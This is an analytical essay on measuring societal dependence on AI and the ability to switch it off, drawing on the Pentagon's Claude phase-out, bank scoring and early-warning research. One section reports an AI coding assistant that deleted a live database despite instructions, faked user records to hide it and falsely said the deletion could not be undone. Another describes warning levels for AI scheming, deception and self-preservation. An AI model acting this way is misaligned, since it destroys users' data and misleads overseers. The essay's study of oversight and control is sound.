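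The second explanation is quite plausible. Nobody at the Pentagon seems to have claimed that Claude was about to cause a disaster. Michael worried that Claude's developer might one day withhold or sabotage it, and six more months of that risk may have seemed tolerable. If officials had found that Claude was leaking the positions of American troops, they might well have switched it off the same night, even with the same staff and no substitute. The seven months are therefore a poor estimate of how long the military would need in an emergency.

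### Why did it take seven months?

Dependence is only one possible reason for a slow removal. Much of the delay came from paperwork. The October statement came 39 days after Hegseth's original deadline, but Davies had added 33 of those days on 2 April by restarting the countdown. That was five weeks into the phase-out, too early for most units to have discovered how hard the move would be. The change in wording between her two memos suggests a legal reason for the second, though she gave no reason.

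The instruction then moved slowly down the chain of command. The Air Force issued its order, which was less than one page long, 49 days after the second memo. Another 49 days passed before the Air Force Research Laboratory sent the formal notice that Breaking Defense obtained, although some contractors had heard earlier. By then, 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory asked contractors to report all their uses of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. When an organisation spends more than half its time passing on an order, its slowness may be mistaken for heavy dependence on the product it has to remove.

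Litigation may have weakened the incentive to hurry. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Breaking Defense pointed out that a victory could have forced agencies and contractors to undo their work. On 27 August, Hegseth's original deadline, Judge Rita Lin struck down the blacklist. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling still left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Neither ruling obliged the department to keep Claude, so litigation is a better explanation for hesitation than for any particular missed date.

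People may also have doubted that the ban would last, which would have given them little reason to comply quickly. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was not fully united on Anthropic, and that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban in early September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

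The remaining explanations do concern the difficulty of the move. Lauren Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months, so a new AI model on a classified network was bound to be slow. Contractors also had trouble finding where Claude was in use. Software companies use one another's products, so a customer may not know that a program sends some of its work to Anthropic. Franklin Turner, a lawyer who specialises in government contracts, told Alper that most suppliers would find it really hard to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their supply chain. Not knowing where an AI model is in use is an obstacle to switching it off, even if none of those uses is important.

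Knowing when an approved substitute for each system became available and when the unit switched to it would help to separate these causes. If the substitute was available on day 60 and the unit switched on day 170, the lack of an approved substitute explains the first 60 days, and retraining, caution or lack of urgency must explain the other 110.

### Exemptions, deadlines and reversals as indicators

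Administrative records from deliberate removals can show where people found it hard to give up an AI system. Exemption requests are the most direct evidence, because a unit that asks for one is saying it can't manage without the product. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon does not appear to have published how many units asked, how many requests Davies approved or how long the exemptions lasted, so outsiders can't check Turner's prediction.

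Even a published count of exemption requests would be ambiguous. Units may have kept quiet because only one senior official could approve an exemption, while a more generous rule would attract requests from people who merely prefer the old product. It is also unclear whether "no viable alternative" refers to a rival model or a team of analysts. Suppose an agency with 200 systems receives 20 exemption requests. If 18 of the units are waiting for a rival model to get clearance, the problem should disappear in a few months, but it may last for years if those 18 have no model or people that could do the work. The exemption rate is 10 percent either way, so the agency would have to record the reason for each request to distinguish the two cases.

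Missed deadlines are easy to observe, but an agency can avoid missing a deadline by repeatedly extending it. The overrun should therefore be measured from the first public deadline. Hegseth allowed 181 days, and officials confirmed completion after 220, an overrun of at most 22 percent. Against the September deadline, the Pentagon was at most six days late and may have finished on time, since the official who spoke on 5 October did not say when use had stopped. Some deadlines are also harder to meet than others, so a 22 percent overrun on a generous schedule could be worse than a 50 percent overrun on an impossible one.

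The time spent on the last tenth of the work could be more revealing, because institutions often move the easy systems first and leave the ones they can hardly do without. At the Pentagon, the first 90 percent took 195 days by Michael's estimate, or about 22 days for each tenth. The last tenth took no more than 25 days, so on these figures the work barely slowed at the end.

But the result depends heavily on what "about 90%" meant. If the true share on 10 September was 85 percent, the pace afterwards was 17 days or less per tenth, faster than before. If it was 95 percent, the pace could have been as slow as 50 days per tenth, more than twice as long as before. Michael's estimate also covered only classified systems, while the October statement covered the whole department. And because Davies had told officials to start with the most critical missions, the last systems left may have been the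 least important instead of the hardest. An institution using this indicator would need a fixed list of systems, with a date and an importance rating for each.

Exemptions can also distort this measure. If an agency moves 90 of 100 systems off the model and exempts the other ten, it can announce that it has fully met its target. The agency should keep exempted systems on the list until they have stopped using the model.

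The last of these signs is a reversal, in which an institution removes a model and later brings it back. The institution may have found that it could not cope without the model, but it may instead have fixed the fault that made the model dangerous, or a court may have overturned the order. The return of Fable 5 fits the second explanation best, since the government lifted its controls after Anthropic had changed the safeguards and made further commitments. Pressure from customers and allies may have sped up the decision, but the public record doesn't show how much.

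Users' behaviour after a reversal is also informative. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) told customers that work Cosmic had rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there unless they switched it back. A customer who didn't switch back probably lost little by giving up Fable 5, or perhaps never read the notice. The software developer Willison (2026) thought on 12 July that OpenAI was winning users because people were unsure how long their subscriptions would include Fable 5. Their departure would show only that they could replace Fable 5 with another model. A reversal is better evidence about withdrawal when the institution had tried working without any AI in the meantime, and neither the Pentagon nor most of Anthropic's customers had done that.

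## Can the measures be combined into a reliable warning?

A government checking whether it could still switch off AI would have to follow many measures at once, such as hospitals' fallback coverage, banks' reversion times and the exemptions military units have requested. A single score would be easier to follow, but its reliability would depend on how the government combined the measures.

### Averages and weakest links

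In a hypothetical assessment, officials score five sectors from 0, where AI is easy to withdraw, to 1, where withdrawal is impossible. Retail and tourism each score 0.1, schools and insurance each score 0.2, and electricity supply scores 0.9. The average of 0.3 looks safe, but a general shutdown would include the electricity companies, and the government would not order one if they could not cope, however easily shops and hotels could manage. A weakest-link rule, which takes the worst score as the result, gives 0.9.

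If the government could exempt electricity, the other four sectors would have an average score of 0.15 and a worst score of 0.2. An exemption only helps if the danger is outside the electricity sector, but officials should still keep the five separate scores, because a summary doesn't show which sector is the obstacle.

The weakest-link rule can also miss growing dependence, because it ignores every sector but the worst. If the other four sectors all rose to 0.8, the worst score would still be 0.9, while the average would jump from 0.3 to 0.82. Measurement errors also tend to inflate the worst score. If 20 sectors all have a true score of 0.3 and each measurement is typically off by 0.1, the highest reading will be about 0.49 on average, compared with about 0.42 for five sectors. A government could therefore make its country look more dependent just by surveying more sectors.

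A compromise is the power mean:

*M* = ((1/*n*) Σ *x*ᵢᵖ)^(1/*p*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the score of sector *i*, *n* is the number of sectors, and *p* sets how heavily the worst scores count. With *p* = 1 the result is the ordinary average, 0.3. With *p* = 4 it is 0.60, and as *p* grows it approaches 0.9. The right *p* cannot be determined from the data, so officials would have to choose a value and justify it.

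All three methods treat the sectors as independent. But a shop that can order its stock by hand still can't open without electricity, so retail's true score in a general shutdown would be close to 0.9 instead of 0.1.

The same choice arises when officials combine different indicators for one institution. The hypothetical bank that needed 36 hours to return to manual fraud screening had full fallback coverage but could hold payments for only 12 hours. If it scored 0 for coverage and 1 for reversion time, the average would be a moderate 0.5, even though the bank could not return to manual screening in time. A weakest-link rule is better when every condition is necessary. An average makes sense when strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when a well-staffed office takes on work from a short-staffed one.

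Provider concentration does not belong in a combined score, because it makes a single provider harder to replace but a general shutdown order easier to enforce.

### Warning levels for AI behaviour

During the Cold War, intelligence agencies developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list in advance the events that would point to an attack, then watch for evidence of them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026), a report for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI systems that escape human control.

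One proposal sets the warning level based on evidence of seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of goals other than those intended in training, and gradual behavioural drift.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real-world use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
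| 2, medium | Isolated real-world incidents, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across several real-world uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm at scale |

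The scale also has a threshold beyond which operators can't restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say what the current level is.

The levels do not measure dependence. It comes up only in the report's background discussion, which quotes the warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that militaries and companies could grow too dependent on automation for people to keep meaningful control. A country whose hospitals could not function for an hour without AI would therefore be at level 0 as long as the AI behaved well.

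Dependence would therefore need its own scale, separate from this one. Bad behaviour by AI systems mainly raises *A*, the greatest loss a decision-maker would accept to be rid of them, while dependence raises *C*, the loss that switching them off would cause. In a country where AI behaves dangerously but people can easily work without it, the government can switch it off. In a country where AI behaves well but nobody can work without it, the government has time to rebuild the fallback. Averaging the two scales would give both countries the same middling score, although they need different responses.

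The framework combines indicators in a useful way, by raising the level when several occur together. A dependence scale could similarly rise when one function has both low fallback coverage and a long reversion time. But its criteria would have to be more precise than the framework's, which analysts could apply differently to the same incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that the company could not undo it. One analyst might rate this level 2, as an isolated incident, while another might choose level 4 because it involved concealment and measurable harm.

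Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) come somewhat closer to describing dependence in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They expect economic and competitive pressure to push people to give AI systems more permissions and more sensitive work, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough access to cause a loss of control as soon as it malfunctions or pursues the wrong goal. They do not know when society will reach that state. Access also differs from dependence, since an AI system with the password to every computer in a company may do nothing that the company would miss.

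### How regulators score important banks

Bank regulators already use a composite score to identify banks whose failure would cause widespread harm. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and substitutability, meaning how easily other banks could take over services such as processing payments and holding securities for clients.

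The score is the bank's average share of the total across the five categories, in hundredths of a percentage point. A bank with 2 percent of the total in every category scores 200. Any bank that scores 130 or more counts as systemically important worldwide and has to hold extra capital. The extra capital ranges from 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets in the lowest group to 3.5 percent in the highest. Supervisors can also add a bank on their own judgement.

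This average can also play down a critical weakness. A bank might have only 0.5 percent of the total in four categories but 12 percent in substitutability, because many investors rely on it to hold their shares. It would score 50 in each of the four categories and 1,200 in substitutability, for an average of 280. But the Basel Committee caps the substitutability score at 500, even though that category is the most relevant to whether anyone could manage without the bank. The cap lowers the bank's average to 140 and its extra capital requirement from 1.5 to 1 percent.

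Fixing the consequences in advance is the best feature of the bank scoring system to copy. A bank knows what a higher score will cost it, and supervisors do not have to negotiate a response each time. A regulator could similarly require more fallback staff for AI functions with higher scores.

Scoring by shares, however, would be a mistake for AI. The shares always add up to 100 percent, so they show which bank matters most but not whether the whole system has become more fragile. If every hospital in a country lost half its fallback coverage in the same year, no hospital's share would change. A dependence score needs fixed units, such as the number of patients a hospital could treat in a day without AI.

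Combining the measures also requires data. Large banks report the figures used to calculate their scores every year, but nobody collects comparable figures for AI. The Financial Stability Board's proposed indicators would supply some of this data for finance, but not data on fallback coverage.

### Is there a point of no return?

A score is more useful if officials know which value is too high. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions that delegate decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Before the threshold, an institution can still rebuild its human expertise in the normal way. Beyond it, rebuilding would still be physically possible, but would cost so much for so long that a rational institution would keep using the AI.

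Sahoo models the decline with an equation for people's capacity to question and change the AI's recommendations:

*P*ₜ₊₁ = *P*ₜ(1 − δ*D*ₜ − α*U*ₜ)

*P* is that capacity in year *t*, *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 if people's capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and forgetting. If AI makes all the decisions and people's capacity goes unused, they lose 17 percent of what remains each year. Half is gone in less than four years, and 5 percent is left after 16.

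Sahoo puts the threshold 15 to 20 years away in the main scenario and 8 to 50 years away with other settings. These dates depend on how much capacity an institution needs to recover. If capacity falls by 17 percent a year, it reaches a threshold of 50 percent in about four years and a threshold of 1 percent in about 25.

The equation also has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can stay level or fall but never rise. Under steady delegation, it eventually drops below any threshold. The form of the equation guarantees that the threshold appears in every scenario, though Sahoo considers this consistency a sign that the result is robust.

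The evidence that lost capacity fails to return comes from the US federal budget. Spending on what Sahoo classifies as prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and did not recover when the financial crisis ended. That is consistent with the theory, but spending is not the same as expertise, and governments used little AI for most of those years. Sahoo also describes these sums as about 86 and 52 percent of all federal spending, which cannot be right because the government spends trillions of dollars a year.

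Sahoo suggests tracking the decline by measuring how often people challenge AI recommendations, how long experts stay in prevention roles, how well institutions coordinate without AI, whether policy drifts towards goals that nobody endorsed, and how much slower people decide than AI does. Personnel records could supply the experts' tenure, and decision logs the number of challenges. The speed comparison is a poor measure because it changes whenever the AI gets faster. If officials always take two days and the AI's time falls from an hour to a minute, the ratio rises from 48 to 2,880 even though the officials are as capable as before.

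Nobody seems to have assembled these data. Sahoo calls for records covering more than 30 years from at least ten organisations. If researchers started collecting them now, they would finish a decade or more after the main scenario's threshold had passed, so they would have to look for older records of outsourcing and automation instead.

### Slowing recovery as an early warning

Another approach is to track how quickly a system recovers from small disturbances, which doesn't require knowing where the threshold is. Many systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, compare it to a ball in a well. In a steep well, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As the sides become shallower, it returns more slowly,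 until a small push is enough to send it out of the well.

In the simplest version, a fixed fraction λ of any disturbance remains after each month. If λ is 0.5, less than a tenth of the disturbance is left after four months. If λ is 0.9, it takes 22 months to fall that far. As λ rises, each month's measurement also becomes more like the previous month's, and the measurements vary more widely because new disturbances arrive before old ones have faded. With random disturbances of the same size, the variance is almost four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5.

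*The enrichment paradox*, which models a sudden collapse of human skill, recommends watching for these signs in people's unaided performance. A hospital could let its nurses rely fully on AI for two weeks each year, then count how many days of unaided practice they needed to return to their usual speed. If they needed three days in the first year, five in the third and twelve in the fifth, the hospital would have reason to worry even if the nurses always recovered.

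The method needs a clear disturbance, a known normal level and many measurements. Five years of quarterly tests produce only 20 results. With so few, a true correlation of 0.5 between one result and the next could easily be estimated as 0.2 or 0.8. The colonoscopy studies compared only two or three periods, which is far too few. Pilots' regular proficiency checks are more promising because they are more frequent, but a pass or fail contains much less information than a score. No institution appears to publish a suitable series of results for work done without AI.

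Slowing recovery also gives false alarms and misses real dangers. Dakos and colleagues report that most of the case studies they reviewed found early warnings useful, but also that the same signals can precede smooth, harmless changes. Warnings are least likely when a random shock pushes a system past its threshold. The simulated collapse in *The enrichment paradox* is partly of that kind, because random fluctuations push people into dependence before the model's equations alone would. The warning signs the paper suggests might therefore work poorly at the threshold it predicts.

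Warnings can also be shorter when one collapse causes another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) studies a slow system that drives a faster one. If the slow system tips, the warning for the fast one typically lasts only about as long as the slow system's collapse. For example, hospitals might depend on a software industry that has been gradually adopting AI for ten years. If suppliers then withdrew their last AI-free products within six months, hospitals might have only about six months' warning, even if they had monitored the industry carefully for the whole decade.

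### Does a high cost show that something is wrong?

Societies depend heavily on electricity, and hardly anybody regards this as a reason to use less of it. A high cost of withdrawing AI might similarly mean only that AI is very useful. The best reply is to separate what people gained from AI from what they have lost since adopting it:

loss on withdrawal = (output with AI − output before AI) + (output before AI − output without AI now)

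A translation agency might have handled 100 documents a day before AI, handle 250 with it, and manage only 60 if the AI stopped today. Of the 190 documents a day it would lose, 150 reflect how useful the AI is. Only the other 40 are a sign of decay, because they reflect skills and staff that the agency no longer has.

This only partly answers the objection, because customers may now need all 250 documents, but the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. The agency can recover the 40 by retraining people, whereas producing the other 150 without AI would take a much larger staff than it ever had.

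The 2020 lockdowns suggest that indicators could also give false alarms, because countries may bear losses that seemed unbearable beforehand. Few people would have predicted in 2019 that governments would close schools and workplaces for months, yet many did so to slow the spread of covid-19. British output fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020.

Mostly *A* changed that spring, so an index of *C* should never be labelled "infeasible" without stating the assumed danger. Power stations, hospitals and food shops also stayed open during the lockdowns, and many office workers could work from home. People put up with a great loss of output while these essential services kept running. A withdrawal of AI that stopped the power supply would be much harder to tolerate, which is another reason to look at the worst-scoring sectors separately.

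### Can institutions and firms manipulate the figures?

Once a score has consequences, institutions will try to improve it, and the easiest way may leave the fallback as weak as before. Some banks lowered their systemic importance scores by reducing certain activities around the end of the year, when regulators took the measurements. In 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. A hospital could similarly improve its score by bringing in retired nurses for the week of its annual drill.

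Sahoo warns of a subtler problem, "legitimacy laundering", in which people become comfortable delegating more decisions to AI because there is a formal procedure for challenging them, even though hardly any challenges succeed. A certificate that an organisation is ready to operate manually could have the same effect if managers took it as permission to use more AI.

The best protection is to measure something that an institution can't improve without improving the fallback. Unannounced drills nearly meet this standard, especially if an outside examiner picks the function to test at random, though a hospital might still neglect tasks that examiners never choose. Unlike questionnaires, drills also give people practice. In simulations from *The enrichment paradox* with a highly capable AI, human skill settled at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable a quarter of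 the time. The model remains untested, and few employers would give up AI for a quarter of their working hours, but it is plausible that working without AI some of the time helps people keep their skills.

Firms may also overstate or understate their dependence on AI. A company that wants an exemption from a shutdown order, or an AI provider that wants to discourage one, has reason to exaggerate the harm that withdrawal would cause. A bank might play down that harm to avoid paying for extra staff or alarming its customers. These incentives do not cancel out, because they vary between firms and over time.

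Regulators can discourage firms from understating or overstating their dependence on AI. A firm that says it could work without AI would have to prove it in an unannounced drill, and one that says it could not would have to build a fallback by a fixed date. The regulator then needs to check only a sample of firms, closely enough that firms expect to lose more than they gain by lying.

Publishing a list of hospitals that cannot operate without AI would also show attackers which systems to hit, and a single national figure based on the weakest score would be nearly as revealing if everyone could guess which sector it came from. Regulators could keep the details confidential and publish only the number of functions that fall below the minimum, after a delay of some months. Outsiders could then no longer check the results, so an independent auditor with access to the full data would have to confirm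 them. Keeping everything secret would be worse, because customers and voters could not press institutions to repair the gaps, and a determined attacker might find them anyway.

### Would the alarm come in time?

Research on lake fisheries gives a mixed answer. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, examined whether warning signs of an ecological collapse would leave managers enough time to prevent it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison explains that indicators can warn of a collapse caused by either overfishing or the loss of shoreline trees. Policy can change fast enough to help only with overfishing, because fishing limits take effect quickly and trees take too long to grow. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) adds that it is often too late to act by the time the harm is visible.

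Some human fallbacks resemble fishing limits, because former staff need only a refresher course, and others resemble trees, because new specialists take years to train. Biggs and colleagues recommend defining critical levels of an indicator instead of only trying to detect changes in it. For fallback coverage, the critical level is roughly:

alarm level = minimum coverage + yearly decline × (years to decide + years to rebuild)

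A hospital that needs at least 50 percent coverage and is losing 4 percentage points a year might take one year to decide and six to train new specialists. It should issue a warning when coverage falls to 78 percent (50 + 4 × 7). If it waited until coverage reached 50 percent, coverage would fall to 22 percent before the first new specialists started work. A call centre with the same minimum and rate of decline that could decide and retrain within six months could wait until 52 percent.

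The hospital's alarm therefore has to sound while everything still looks fine, which makes it hard to persuade anyone to pay for a response. This is a practical case of Collingridge's dilemma, and better measurement won't remove it. Faster decisions help more, since each year saved would lower the hospital's alarm level by 4 points. Biggs and colleagues also stress the need for policy processes to respond faster.

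### Will slow trends continue?

The formula for the alarm level assumes that coverage keeps falling at a steady rate, but society may resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for including only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out resistance that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Similar conflicts could send the spread of AI down different paths, reverse it or stop it suddenly, and the effects could differ between the United States, China and Europe.

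The paper uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology exists. A warning can therefore prevent the outcome it predicts. If an alarm leads hospitals to retrain their nurses and no crisis follows, the alarm will look false. To judge the warning fairly, researchers would have to compare those hospitals with others that received no alarm or ignored it.

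The critique also points out that none of the five families of indicators measures political resistance to switching AI off. As AI spreads, more workers, suppliers and investors earn their living from it, and they could form a political bloc that opposes any withdrawal. A government might then be unable to switch off a system even if hospitals and banks could manage without it. Counting the people whose income depends on AI would be a crude but feasible way to start measuring this resistance.

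Slow trends can still be useful. The paper allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden upheaval, and it calls its historical parallels heuristic. Resistance to AI also wouldn't restore what people had already lost. If voters forced hospitals to stop using AI in 2035, nurses would need the same retraining as after any other withdrawal. It is sensible to keep separate series for each country and sector, record strikes, bans and new laws beside the numbers, and avoid extrapolating in a straight line decades ahead.

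### Who should measure, and what should an alarm trigger?

No single organisation has all the necessary data.

| Who | What they could measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | How much each customer uses AI, and every outage | They can't see what customers could do without AI |
| Institutions that use AI | Unaided performance, staffing and reversion time | They may flatter their own results |
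| Sector regulators | The same drill at many institutions | They see only their own sector |
| National statistics offices | Use and staffing across the economy | They rely mostly on what firms tell them |
| A national emergency agency | How a failure in one sector would affect others | It depends on data from everyone else |

It makes sense to start with sector regulators, because many can already inspect institutions and demand information. The emergency agency could then combine their results and run an exercise that covers several sectors at once. Providers could help check what institutions report, for example by identifying a bank that reports little use of AI but sends a million requests a day.

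A crossed threshold should prompt institutions to rebuild their fallbacks, so that a decision to switch AI off remains possible. It should not automatically lead to a shutdown, because high dependence is not evidence that an AI system is dangerous, and switching a system off does the most harm when dependence is high. Evidence of danger, such as the behaviours in the Institute for Security and Technology's framework, is what should prompt that decision.

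The first response to an alarm should take little time and money, because many alarms will be false. Suppose a regulator tests 100 functions a year and two have become too dependent on AI. If the test catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will produce about 1.6 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only about a quarter will be genuine. Requiring a second, independent and equally accurate test to confirm each alarm would raise that share to about 84 percent, but the regulator would then miss 36 percent of real cases instead of 20. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor incidents will make people sceptical of the whole danger, and false alarms about dependence could have the same effect.

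If the second test confirms the first, the institution could be required to keep its older software installed and stop cutting the staff who can work without AI. These steps cost relatively little and prevent further losses while managers plan a better solution. If coverage is still below the minimum a year later, the regulator could set a deadline for restoring it and forbid the institution from handing more of that function to AI in the meantime. An official who wanted to waive any of these steps would have to give written reasons, so that doing nothing would no longer be the easiest choice.

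If nobody could restore a function in time after its AI was switched off, the remaining option is to make the AI less dangerous while it stays on. Stix and colleagues recommend giving AI systems only the permissions they need for their task, monitoring them closely and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. An electricity company that could not balance its grid without AI could at least prevent it from changing its own software or reaching the company's other computers.
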